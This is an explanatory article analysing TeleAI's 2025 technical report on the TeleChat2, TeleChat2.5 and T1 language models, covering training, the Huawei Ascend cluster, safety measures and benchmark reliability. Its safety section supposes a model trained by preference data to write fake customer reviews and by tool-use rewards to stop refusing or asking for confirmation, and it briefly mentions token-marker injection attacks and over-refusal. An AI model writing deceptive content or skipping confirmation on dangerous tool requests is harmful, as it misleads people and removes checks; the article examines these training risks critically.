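# China Telecom's 2025 Technical Report on TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1

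## What are TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1, and how were they built?

TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 are large language models from the Institute of Artificial Intelligence (TeleAI) of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned telecommunications operator. They are chat models that work mainly in Chinese and English. Their weights are open, which means anyone can download their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes all three lines. They succeed a much smaller family called TeleChat, which *TeleChat Technical Report* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented in January 2024. TeleAI trained the first TeleChat on Nvidia chips and the later models on Huawei chips. China Telecom offered the first of those later models as proof that China could train large language models without foreign hardware.

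TeleChat2 is the general-purpose line. TeleChat2.5 is newer and answers quickly because it skips visible reasoning. T1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more time and helps most with mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues describe each line in two sizes, 35 billion (35B) and 115 billion (115B) parameters. A 7B TeleChat2 also exists, according to TeleAI's *星辰语义大模型 TeleChat2*, a guide to running the models on Huawei hardware, but the 2025 report does not cover it.

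### The training pipeline

Each of these models begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. A base model can continue a passage but is not yet trained to answer a user. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to do this with example questions and answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers to the same question to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

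TeleChat2 went through pretraining, SFT and then DPO. For TeleChat2.5 and T1, TeleAI gave the base model a second round of pretraining on more specialised text, then applied SFT, DPO and finally RL.

TeleBase2, the base model of TeleChat2, was trained on 10 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, social media, academic papers, code and material from more than twenty industries. Testing different mixtures of this data at 115B parameters would have cost too much, so the team tested them on 3B and 7B models and scaled up the most promising one. They learned from these trials that the share of English should not fall too far, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the lower average quality of Chinese text. During the main run, they tested the model every 100 billion tokens and added more data in the areas where it was weak. The share of mathematics and code rose as training went on.

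The first stage used sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. TeleAI then lengthened them to 32,000, 128,000 and, for the 35B model only, 256,000 tokens, and found that 50 billion training tokens were enough for each step. The models mark a token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation, at a speed that depends on a constant called the base. TeleAI raised the base from 1 million at 32,000 tokens to 40 million at 256,000, which slows the rotation and keeps distant positions distinguishable. Finally, it averaged the parameters of the last five saved versions of the model.

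Wang and colleagues say very little about the second round of pretraining and do not give its length in tokens. TeleAI's model card, *TeleChat2.5*, calls the strengthened base model TeleBase2.5 and describes large amounts of synthetic science and programming text in its training data, written mostly around individual pieces of knowledge to keep errors out. Each stage used harder and better data than the one before. At the end, TeleAI merged several saved versions of the model, giving more weight to those that performed better.

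For SFT, the team gathered questions from public datasets and generated more where a category was thin or too easy. Human annotators wrote answers to the hard mathematics and reasoning questions, while other strong models supplied many of the rest. To set the proportions of the categories, which range from coding to safety, Wang and colleagues used a rule that they applied over several rounds:

new share of category *i* = old share × κ^((sᵢ − s̄) / μ)

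Here sᵢ is the training step at which the model's perplexity on held-out examples of category *i* (a measure of how badly it predicts them) is lowest, and s̄ is the same step for the mixture as a whole. The best settings were κ = 10 and μ = 15,000. With these settings, a category whose perplexity bottoms out 15,000 steps later than the mixture's gets ten times its old share, and one that bottoms out early gets a smaller share. The shares are then rescaled to add up to one.

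TeleAI built the preference pairs for DPO from a tenth of the SFT questions, plus some new ones. For each question it collected one answer from each of a pool of other models, some open and some proprietary, and several from its own. Automatic checks scored answers to mathematics and coding problems. For open-ended questions, an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, gave marks from 0 to 10 for usefulness, adherence to instructions, integrity and accuracy. The preferred answer needed at least 8 points and a lead of at least 2, because such judges are unstable and a small gap may not reflect a real difference in quality. The rejected answer always came from a TeleChat model, so that the model would learn from its own mistakes. This produced 98,273 pairs, and the team ran the procedure for three rounds, each with new answers from the latest models.

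The team used reinforcement learning (RL) more narrowly, to train mathematics, coding and the use of external tools. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, so the team dropped problems that ask for a proof. In coding, the model's programs had to pass tests in a sandbox. In tool use, a call with exactly the right format and content earned +1 and any other call earned −1. Where no tool was needed, another language model graded the reply, and the team rescaled the grade to the same range. The team also removed tool questions that the model already got right every time, leaving two medium questions for every hard one.

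For the first TeleChat, He and colleagues used RL to steer the chat model towards answers people preferred, with a reward model trained on answers that people had rated good, medium or bad. By 2025, DPO had taken over that task, and most of the RL signal came from correctness checks.

Wang and colleagues give a single description of SFT and DPO for all three lines. Some of the details may not apply to TeleChat2, because it already existed in 2024 and the TeleChat answers in the preference data came from TeleChat2.5 and T1. However, according to the TeleChat2.5 model card, that model's fine-tuning methods carry on from those of TeleChat2.

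### How much changed from the first TeleChat

The models in the 2025 report differ from the first TeleChat family mostly in size. The first family had models of 3B, 7B and 12B parameters. The table compares the largest of them with the two sizes in the 2025 report.

| | TeleChat-12B | 35B models | 115B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 38 | 64 | 96 |
| Hidden size | 5,120 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 48 | 64 |
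| Vocabulary | 160,256 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Pretraining tokens | 1.2 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training cluster | 640 Nvidia A100 GPUs | about 8,000 Ascend NPUs (whole cluster) | about 8,000 Ascend NPUs (whole cluster) |

Both generations have nearly the same design. They are dense transformers, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token, and they use the same type of normalization, activation function and position encoding. Apart from the larger base for long texts, the one notable change is in how the 115B models handle attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones. Their 64 attention heads share 8 sets of stored keys and values, instead of each keeping its own as is traditional. This cuts the memory they take up in a long conversation to an eighth.

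It is unclear how much the training data grew. Wang and colleagues say that the pretraining data went from "the previous 3 trillion tokens" to 10 trillion. However, the report by He and colleagues lists 0.8 trillion tokens for the 3B model, 1.0 trillion for the 7B and 1.2 trillion for the 12B, and a workshop version of it, *TeleChat* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), repeats the figures for the two larger models. The 2025 figure probably comes from the first generation's model card, TeleAI's *星辰语义大模型-TeleChat* (2024), which lists 3 trillion tokens for the 12B base model and 1.5 trillion for the 7B. The card also mentions an improved 12B model from May 2024, which might account for part of the difference, but TeleAI has not explained it.

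The difference affects estimates of training computation, which grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens. The 115B model took about 80 times as much computation as the 12B based on the 2024 report's figure, or about 32 times as much based on the model card's.

### The Ascend cluster

TeleAI trained the new models on an Atlas 900 A2 cluster with about 8,000 Ascend NPUs, Huawei's AI processors. The cluster is at a Shanghai computing centre run by CTYun, China Telecom's cloud business. The software framework, MindSpore, is also Huawei's. Wang and colleagues thank two Huawei teams for engineering help.

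A 115B model does not fit on one processor, so in the standard set-up TeleAI spread each copy over 64 NPUs, cutting the layers into eight consecutive stages and the matrices inside each layer into eight pieces. On 6,144 NPUs, 96 copies ran in parallel on different data. Later stages sit idle until they receive output from earlier ones. This idle time grows when more copies share a batch of fixed size, because each copy then has fewer pieces of work to keep its stages busy. TeleAI reduced the idle time by giving each device several non-adjacent groups of layers, which required more communication.

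Engineers usually express the result as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that goes into arithmetic the model strictly needs:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the hardware's peak compute that goes to the model's own training operations, roughly six per parameter for each token in a dense model. Idle time and communication lower it. For the 115B model with 8,000-token sequences, Wang and colleagues report an MFU of 36.3% on 512 NPUs, 33.8% on 4,096 and 34.1% on 6,144. With 128,000-token sequences on 4,096 NPUs, it was 34.5%. MFU fell by only about two percentage points when the cluster grew twelvefold, which is a good result for the scaling method. They give no figure for all 8,000 NPUs.

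He and colleagues had reported a peak of 180 trillion operations per second per GPU on the A100 cluster, or 57.6% of the theoretical 312 trillion. That peak is not directly comparable with the much lower MFU figures, which describe whole training configurations. To save memory, He and colleagues also recomputed intermediate results during training. MFU excludes this repeated work, and they do not say whether their 180 trillion includes it. If it includes a full recomputation, a quarter of the arithmetic was repetition and the comparable figure would be nearer 43%. Their models were also about a tenth of the size or less and trained on hundreds of chips rather than thousands, which makes high utilization easier to reach.

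The Huawei cluster's speed can't be calculated from its MFU of 34%, because the 2025 report gives neither the exact Ascend chip nor its peak speed. TeleAI's guide allows a rough estimate. It lists fine-tuning of the 115B model at 158 tokens per second per processor, or about 109 trillion useful operations per second on each one. If pretraining ran at a similar rate, 6,144 NPUs would have needed around four months for 10 trillion tokens. The report gives no training duration to check this against.

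Wang and colleagues count 184 hardware failures during pretraining, the main cause of interruptions. Optical modules, which connect the servers through fibre, failed 36 times, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds the processors, failed 33 times. Ordinary memory and data-processing units failed 14 times each. The categories for the AI cores and the NPUs themselves total only eight failures. The largest category, "Others", has 57, so nearly a third of the failures have no stated cause.

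After stricter inspections and faster recovery procedures, the mean time between failures was 4 days, the longest gap was 21 days, and the longest unbroken training run lasted 288 hours (12 days). Weekly uptime stayed above 99%. The four-day mean cannot cover all 184 failures, because at that rate they would have taken two years. It probably applies to core hardware in the middle and late stages of training, and failures must have been much more frequent earlier. If all 184 occurred during a run of about four months, there was more than one failure a day on average.

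Wang and colleagues report that they still lacked efficient tools for diagnosing faults. Error codes were hard to interpret, engineers struggled to find the machine where a fault had started, and they could not properly monitor the space and performance of the shared storage. These problems lengthened the stoppages. TeleAI's own record does not show whether an Nvidia cluster would have done better, because He and colleagues say only that training took a month including downtime.

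### The claim of self-sufficiency

In 2024, TeleAI announced that it had trained TeleChat2-115B and a second, unnamed model with 1 trillion parameters on tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. The institute said in a statement that this showed China had "truly realised total self-sufficiency in domestic LLM training" (quoted by Jiang in *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters*). The statement did not name the chip supplier, but Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* noted that China Telecom had earlier said it used Ascend processors.

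The claim came as US export controls limited China's access to the most advanced chips. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says Chinese firms are increasingly forced to use domestic alternatives "that are not as good". Those alternatives were also in short supply. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to a Reuters report cited by Silicon UK.

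The technical report supports TeleAI's central claim that it pretrained a 115B model on thousands of Huawei processors with Huawei's software. The configurations, efficiency figures and failure counts are detailed and believable. The report is also more credible because it describes difficulties such as unreadable error codes, which a report written for publicity would be unlikely to discuss at length.

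The technical report does not support the rest of the statement. The cluster it describes has about 8,000 NPUs, not tens of thousands. It does not describe a trillion-parameter model; Wang and colleagues say only that MindSpore's methods allow efficient scaling to that size. They do not say who made the processors, memory or optical modules, so the report does not show whether the supply chain was domestic as well as the brand. According to the introduction, all three model lines were trained on the Ascend cluster, but the engineering details concern pretraining, and there are no comparable figures for SFT, DPO or RL.

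Even if the hardware was self-sufficient, some of the data came from outside sources. The preference data drew on answers from other developers' models, including proprietary ones that Wang and colleagues do not name, and the mathematics problems for RL came from two public datasets on Hugging Face, an American platform.

Later evidence for the larger scale comes from *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), written by TeleAI and Huawei staff. It describes models of 105 billion to 1.119 trillion parameters trained on Ascend clusters, the largest on 8,192 devices. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they need much less computation than dense models of the same size. The report does not link its largest model to the unnamed model of 2024.

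The Ascend hardware still needed work. The chips have a power-saving mode that slows the clock when operations are very short. Training these models involves many short operations, so the chips kept slowing down during training. Changing the firmware raised throughput by 25–30% on tasks with 4,096 devices. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting utilization as high but, unlike the July report, give no MFU figure.

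## What did TeleAI do to make the models safe, and how does that differ from 2024?

The 2025 report has no section on safety. Wang and colleagues mention a few safety steps, mostly filters, while describing how they cleaned the pretraining data and prepared examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In 2024, TeleAI described a larger role for people. Annotators followed a rule about sensitive topics, reviewers checked answers for harmlessness, and TeleAI used human ratings based partly on safety to guide the last stage of training.

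### Filters on the pretraining data

The team removed texts with "an excessive number of dirty words", a rule listed alongside checks on length and punctuation. They then used language models to assess the text for relevance, coherence and fluency, and to flag anything potentially toxic, biased or inappropriate. Wang and colleagues do not give the word list, the threshold or the amount of text they removed. They also do not say whether they deleted the flagged text or only sampled it less often.

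Counting offensive words catches abusive forum posts, but it misses a politely worded racist essay and may remove a novel with coarse dialogue. The second filter probably mattered more because it uses a language model, which can judge meaning. Filtering training data makes a base model less likely to produce abuse, but it can't teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

### Safety examples in fine-tuning

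The models have to learn that in later training, and safety was one of the categories of SFT data. Wang and colleagues chart the mix of categories, but they don't state the number of safety examples in the text, and they print no examples. It is therefore unclear whether TeleAI wanted the models to refuse dangerous questions outright, offer a safer alternative, or do something else.

It is also unclear how TeleAI chose the answers to safety questions. For open-ended questions, strong models wrote the answers, an LLM judge scored them for fluency, coherence and relevance, and TeleAI kept only the best. If safety questions went through the same procedure, a well-written harmful answer could have scored higher than a clumsy refusal.

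A later check would have caught some of these. TeleAI compared the answers with a database of sensitive keywords, and human annotators reviewed the ones that matched. This corrects false alarms better than it catches harmful answers that the filter missed. The filter may flag a refusal to explain how to build a bomb because it contains the word "bomb", and an annotator can then clear it. Harmful instructions that contain none of the listed words get through unless an annotator notices them while checking open-ended answers for accuracy. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the filter also covered the long reasoning that T1 writes before its answers.

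The amount of safety data depended on TeleAI's rule for balancing the SFT categories, which favours those whose perplexity bottoms out late. Suppose safety examples make up 4% of the data, and their low point comes 3,000 steps later than that of the mixture as a whole. With TeleAI's settings, the multiplier is

10^(3,000/15,000) = 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58

and the share rises to 6.3%. If the other categories keep their old shares, the total is now 102.3%, and rescaling brings safety to 6.2%. Had the low point come 3,000 steps early instead, the multiplier would have been 0.63 and safety would have ended up at about 2.6%.

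The formula contains no measure of data quality, although Wang and colleagues present the rule as a way to favour high-quality data. It uses only when perplexity reaches its lowest point, not how low it gets. The held-out examples are 1% of TeleAI's own training data, so for safety the rule depends on how quickly the model learns to imitate TeleAI's safety answers. Refusals tend to use a few stock phrases, so if many of the safety answers were refusals, the model probably learned them early and the rule cut their share.

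That may have been harmless, or even useful, because a model trained on too many refusals can start to refuse ordinary requests. To find out, TeleAI would have had to ask the model dangerous questions and check its answers, but the rule doesn't use any such test.

### What the preference pairs could teach

Direct preference optimization (DPO) came next. Wang and colleagues describe its loss, the quantity that training reduces, in words. With their settings, the standard formula for one pair of answers is

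L = −log σ(0.1 × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]) + 0.2 × NLL(y⁺)

Here x is the question, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the same model assigned to it before DPO. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. NLL(y⁺), the negative log-likelihood, is a penalty that grows as the preferred answer becomes less probable.

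At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so the bracket is zero and the first term is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer about 150 times more probable and the rejected one about 150 times less probable, the bracket reaches 10 and the term falls to 0.31.

Nothing in this formula concerns harm. The model can learn about safety from it only if the safer answer is the preferred one. For open-ended questions, an LLM judge chose the preferred answer, and harmlessness is not among its four criteria. The nearest criterion is "integrity", which could mean honesty. But "integrity" is also a common translation of 完整性, which means completeness, and Wang and colleagues do not define it.

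TeleAI's method could go wrong if, for example, a user asks for ten fake five-star reviews of their own restaurant, each in the voice of a different customer. One model might write ten lively reviews, while a TeleChat model might decline because fake reviews mislead people, and offer to draft a card inviting real customers to leave reviews. On the four criteria, a judge might give the fake reviews 9 and the refusal 5. The pair would then clear both of TeleAI's score thresholds, and DPO would train the model to write the fake reviews.

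In practice, the judge may well have marked the fake reviews down. Most strong language models have had safety training, and they often penalise harmful answers without being told to. That training also makes many of them refuse harmful requests, so the pool of answers may have contained few harmful ones.

It is also possible that every model refuses and the judge rates the refusals only moderately useful. No answer then reaches the 8 points that a preferred answer needs, so the question drops out of the data and DPO doesn't train the model either to answer it or to refuse.

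The preference data probably included some safety questions, because TeleAI drew on its SFT questions for DPO. It also added pairs based on bad answers from the previous model, though Wang and colleagues do not say whether any of those answers were unsafe. With at most four pairs per question, the 98,273 pairs cover at least about 24,600 questions. All the samples were shorter than 8,192 tokens, while the models accept conversations of up to 128,000. Wang and colleagues saw no loss of long-context performance from training on short samples, but they do not mention checking whether the models also behave safely in long conversations.

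### Two accounts of the reinforcement learning

TeleAI then trained TeleChat2.5 and T1 with reinforcement learning (RL). Wang and colleagues describe rewards only for mathematics, coding and tool use. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, in batches of 128 questions. TeleAI kept sampling until the batch contained only questions with both right and wrong answers, because a question whose answers are all right or all wrong gives the model nothing to compare.

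When a question needed no tool, a language model graded the reply, and it might have improved safety by giving harmful replies low scores. When a question did need a tool, the scoring penalised everything except the exact expected call, including refusals and requests for confirmation. That makes sense for looking up the weather, but if any of the questions asked for something dangerous, it would have trained the model not to refuse or ask for confirmation. Wang and colleagues do not mention screening for such questions.

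In its model card for TeleChat2.5, TeleAI gives a different account. It divides the training after pretraining into three phases:

- fine-tuning on rewritten answers that combine complex reasoning with general question answering
- RL with rule-based rewards for mathematics, logic and programming
- RL on more than ten types of task, of which the card names five: safety compliance (安全合规), instruction following, function calls, mathematical reasoning and code generation

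Safety compliance is first in the card's list, but Wang and colleagues do not mention it in their account of RL. The card does not mention DPO, and TeleAI does not address the difference in either document.

The card doesn't describe how the safety phase worked, and it leaves out the questions, the reward and the amount of data. The reward matters because rewarding refusals on listed topics would produce a very different model from rewarding careful, helpful answers. The card also covers only TeleChat2.5, so it isn't evidence that T1 had the same training. But given the card, the omission of safety from the report's RL section doesn't prove that TeleAI did no safety RL.

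### The safety steps of 2024

For the first TeleChat, He and colleagues began with what they called security filtering, using several classifiers to find and remove violent, politically sensitive and otherwise inappropriate text. They preferred high recall to high precision, so that the filter would miss little even if it also removed a lot of harmless text. As a result, the model probably saw less ordinary writing about politics. They add that the removed text could serve as negative examples in RL.

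They also disguised personal data and designed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to resist injection attacks, in which users presumably type the hidden markers that indicate who is speaking. Wang and colleagues describe nothing similar to either measure.

Human annotators played a large part in the fine-tuning. They generally put helpfulness first, but on sensitive topics such as politics, violence and pornography they were told to put safety first and avoid harmful content. Reviewers and engineers then checked the samples for harmlessness, fluency, helpfulness and truthfulness, and excluded those that fell short. The collection contained more than 100,000 samples. Wang and colleagues give no comparable rule for cases where a helpful answer would be harmful.

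The reward model used for RL in 2024 learned to predict how people would rate an answer. Safety was the first criterion that He and colleagues list for the ratings of good, medium and bad, before factuality and fluency. The team turned these labels into pairs and trained the reward model with the loss that Meta had used for Llama 2:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

Here r is the reward model's score and m is a margin, which is larger when the two labels are further apart. A good answer therefore has to beat a bad one by more than a medium one. TeleAI's 2025 DPO loss has no such margin, so a pair with a gap of two points counts the same as a pair with a gap of eight.

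| Labels in the pair | Share of training pairs | Margin | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 18.2% | 1 | 70.1% |
| Medium and bad | 21.1% | 2/3 | 66.0% |
| Good and medium | 65.7% | 1/3 | 86.4% |

These figures are odd because the shares add up to 105% and the reward model did best at telling good answers from medium ones, which should be harder than telling good from bad. Swapped entries might explain this, but the same numbers appear in the workshop paper that TeleAI published in August 2024.

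If they are right, the reward model was weakest at recognising bad answers, the category that should include unsafe ones. It misranked a third of the pairs containing one medium and one bad answer, compared with half for random guessing. "Bad" also covered answers that were merely false or badly written, so there is no separate figure for safety.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method, then made high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. He and colleagues say the aim was to make outputs "consistent with safety and norms". The run lasted only 400 steps. As with the LLM judge of 2025, a single score covered every criterion, so an unsafe answer could still score well if it was accurate and fluent.

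### Less safety work, or a shorter description?

The 2025 report describes less safety work than the 2024 report, but that alone is weak evidence that TeleAI did less of it. TeleAI had already shortened its account once while describing the same generation of models. Its workshop paper on the first TeleChat family reports the same collection of more than 100,000 annotated samples but omits the safety-first rule and the harmlessness review. The TeleChat2.5 model card also lists safety training that the 2025 report omits. Wang and colleagues refer back to the first TeleChat for some of their methods, such as removing duplicate text, and may have carried over other steps without repeating them.

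People do seem to have done less of the safety work in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, people rated answers on named criteria that included safety. In 2025, a language model rated answers to open-ended questions, using four criteria that do not name safety. Wang and colleagues describe this procedure in enough detail to give its thresholds, so they would probably have mentioned any separate human safety ratings. People also wrote and reviewed the safety examples in 2024, whereas the only safety task that Wang and colleagues describe for people in 2025 is checking answers flagged by the keyword filter.

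Human judgement about safety therefore probably had less influence on the newer models. The total amount of safety work could have increased or decreased, particularly if the RL phase in the model card was large.

Outsiders can't answer this question by examining the data. The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues how open AI models are, lists TeleChat2.5's pretraining and later training data as not specified or documented. For the first TeleChat, TeleAI released about a terabyte of its cleaned pretraining text, so others could see what had passed the filters.

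### What TeleAI means by safety

In both reports, safety mostly means keeping unwanted content out of the model's answers. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, which may be why He and colleagues group violent text, political text and private data under "security". Some of this would not count as safety everywhere, since a filter for politically sensitive text protects the company that runs the model at least as much as its users.

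The 2024 report by He and colleagues includes two examples of safe behaviour. In one, a user wants to buy drugs that make them feel happy, and TeleChat declines to recommend any and refers them to a doctor. In the other, a user wants to go upstairs and hit a child who runs around at night. TeleChat rules out violence and suggests talking to others in the household or installing surveillance cameras. The 2025 report has no such examples, and its terms, "toxic, biased, or inappropriate content" and "sensitive keyword", are too general to show what TeleAI considered unsafe.

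Neither report discusses whether the models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or whether they could deceive people or escape human control. The omission of cyberattacks was a minor gap for the first TeleChat, because its 7B chat model solved only 14.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test.

The newer models had far more training in this area, including tens of millions of coding examples and about 110,000 examples of tool use from public datasets alone. Wang and colleagues describe checks that the code runs and that the tool calls are correct, but none for malicious requests. They ran the generated code in a "secure" sandbox, which protects TeleAI's own machines but doesn't limit the code the finished model will write for users.

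## What do the report's evaluations show, and do they test safety?

Wang and colleagues tested the finished models on four public benchmarks, and none of them is a safety test:

- MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems. The score is the percentage that the model solves.
- AlignBench has 683 questions in Chinese. An LLM judge marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the overall score is an average.
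- IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of keywords. The score is the percentage that the model follows.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can call software tools correctly. Wang and colleagues report only the part with single requests in Python, where a program checks the structure of each call without running it.

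BFCL also has tests of longer conversations and of hallucination, but Wang and colleagues give no scores for these.

### Does T1 outperform o1-mini and GPT-4o?

The abstract's main claim is that T1-115B outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. The table shows their scores alongside those of TeleAI's other 115B models and some Chinese competitors.

| Model | Reasons at length first | MATH500 | AlignBench | IFEval | BFCL |
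|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1-115B | yes | 94.0 | 8.22 | 80.15 | 83.39 |
| o1-mini | yes | 90.0 | 7.91 | 79.07 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 97.2 | 8.43 | 83.70 | 88.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 93.0 | 8.27 | 85.92 | 86.82 |
| TeleChat2.5-115B | no | 87.0 | 7.94 | 80.93 | 83.39 |
| TeleChat2-115B | no | 72.0 | 7.76 | 79.25 | 77.47 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | no | 75.0 | 7.49 | 80.18 | 78.65 |
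| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 90.2 | 8.06 | 86.10 | 77.66 |

T1-115B scored higher than o1-mini on all three tests for which both have scores. In mathematics it solved 20 more problems out of 500, a lead of 4 points that is probably more than luck. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.1 points for T1-115B, 1.3 for o1-mini, and about 1.7 for the difference between them. On IFEval the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so T1-115B's lead of 1.08 points could easily be luck.

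The claim about GPT-4o is true on three of the four tests. T1-115B leads by 19 points in mathematics and is also ahead on AlignBench and BFCL. GPT-4o leads on IFEval by 0.03 points, which is less than the value of one prompt and in practice a tie. The comparison favours T1 because, unlike GPT-4o, it reasons at length before it answers. TeleChat2.5-115B is a fairer match for GPT-4o, and it scored higher on all four tests, though only by 0.75 points on IFEval.

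T1 looks weaker compared with the best Chinese models of the time. DeepSeek-R1 beat T1-115B on every test. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so T1-115B needs roughly three times as much computation per token to get lower scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, little more than a quarter of T1-115B's size, beat it on three tests and solved only five fewer problems on MATH500. Wang and colleagues list Qwen3-32B in a separate table with the 35B models, so its scores never appear beside T1-115B's.

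These competitors all date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The scores show where TeleAI stood in mid-2025.

TeleAI's progress over its own earlier models is clearer, although most of it is in mathematics. The 115B models' MATH500 score rose from 72 for TeleChat2 to 87 for TeleChat2.5 and 94 for T1, while their IFEval scores hardly changed. In 2024, He and colleagues reported that the first-generation 7B chat model solved 10.3% of the problems in MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. TeleBase2-115B solved about 72% before any chat training.

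Wang and colleagues also claim substantial improvements in coding in the abstract, but they give no coding scores for the finished models. They ran four coding tests on the base models only, and the final version of TeleBase2-115B did worse than Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B on all of them. It beat Qwen2.5-72B on six of the 19 benchmarks for base models, including three in mathematics. The missing scores also matter for safety because a model's coding ability can affect the risk of cyberattacks.

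### How reliable are the scores?

The text does not match the tables in one place. Wang and colleagues write that TeleChat2.5-35B beat a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's answers) by 5.67 points on IFEval and 3.97 on BFCL. In their table, the scores they quote belong to T1-35B, and its IFEval lead is 78.26 − 73.33 = 4.93 points, not 5.67. TeleChat2.5-35B leads by 5.19 and 2.14 points. Both TeleAI models beat the distilled model on both tests, so this careless mistake does not change the result.

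A more serious discrepancy is in TeleChat2.5-35B's MATH500 score, which is 77 in the 2025 report and 85 on TeleAI's model card, a difference of 40 problems. The card's score may come from a later version of the model or different test settings, but TeleAI doesn't explain the difference. A score of 85 puts the model above Qwen2.5-32B (82) and Qwen3-32B without reasoning (83), while 77 puts it below both.

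T1-115B and TeleChat2.5-115B have the same BFCL score, 83.39. This could be a coincidence, but the 35B versions of the two models differ by nearly two points, so it could also be a copying error.

Wang and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each test. This matters most for T1, because they generated its answers with some randomness, so its score would vary from run to run. They also may not have measured all the competitors in the same way. A single run on 500 problems can only produce a percentage score that is a multiple of 0.2, but the distilled DeepSeek model's score is 94.3, so that figure must be an average of several runs or come from a different set-up.

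The training data also resembled the tests. TeleAI modelled its instruction-following examples on IFEval, used BFCL's method to balance its tool-use examples, and trained on MATH's training set. This is common and accepted practice, but it makes the scores a better guide to performance on these tests than on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues do not describe checking the training data for test questions.

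Another problem with AlignBench is that its scores depend on the model used as judge, which Wang and colleagues do not name. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *AlignBench*, used a 2023 version of GPT-4. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a dataset of Chinese preference pairs, used GPT-4o and had to rerun the other models for a fair comparison. T1's score of 8.22 is therefore not comparable with AlignBench scores from other papers.

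Liu and colleagues checked their judge against people on 3,200 answers from eight models. When people preferred one answer to another, the judge agreed about 75% of the time. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.998 with human ratings. But those models ranged from GPT-4 to a weak 7B model, which makes them easy to rank. The check therefore gives less reason to trust a gap as small as T1-115B's 0.31-point lead over o1-mini.

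### What "alignment" means in AlignBench

AlignBench measures whether a chatbot understands a request and answers it well. Wang and colleagues describe it as a test of alignment "with human values and real-world requirements", which sounds close to the meaning of alignment in AI safety. There, the word usually means that a system's goals and behaviour match what people want, including when the system is powerful enough to do harm. Liu and colleagues divided the questions into eight categories. Their published results show that mathematics and logic together make up half of the overall score, and the six language categories share the other half equally.

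| Category | Questions | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 112 | 25% |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 25% |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 8.3% |
| Task-oriented role play | 116 | 8.3% |
| Writing ability | 75 | 8.3% |
| Fundamental language ability | 68 | 8.3% |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 58 | 8.3% |
| Open-ended questions | 38 | 8.3% |

A model can therefore score as more "aligned" by getting better at mathematics. T1-115B scored 0.28 points higher than TeleChat2.5-115B. If TeleAI used the standard weights, a 0.56-point improvement in mathematics and logic would by itself account for the whole difference.

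The judge considers different qualities in different categories. For mathematics, these are correctness, user satisfaction, logical coherence and completeness. The only quality that sounds related to safety is "fairness and responsibility", which applies only to the 38 open-ended questions, where users ask for opinions or advice. The other three qualities for those questions are correctness, user satisfaction and creativity. A model that lost a full point on every open-ended question for irresponsible answers would score only 0.08 lower overall.

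The test has no dangerous questions, because Liu and colleagues required every question to be "safe and insensitive", meaning free of sensitive content. This was a reasonable choice for a test of everyday usefulness, but a model willing to explain how to make a bomb could still get a perfect score. A harmful answer to an ordinary question might lose marks, since the lowest mark in the human check covered answers that were irrelevant, incorrect or potentially harmful.

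### Truthfulness and factual accuracy

The result most relevant to safety comes from TruthfulQA, which Wang and colleagues list as a commonsense benchmark. It has questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up the same mistakes.

TeleAI's models did poorly compared with Qwen2.5. TeleBase2-115B scored 62.6 after training on sequences of 8,000 tokens and 61.0 after TeleAI extended the sequences to 128,000, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 71.0. The gap was wider for the smaller models. The three versions of TeleBase2-35B scored between 54.0 and 57.2, against 70.0 for Qwen2.5-32B.

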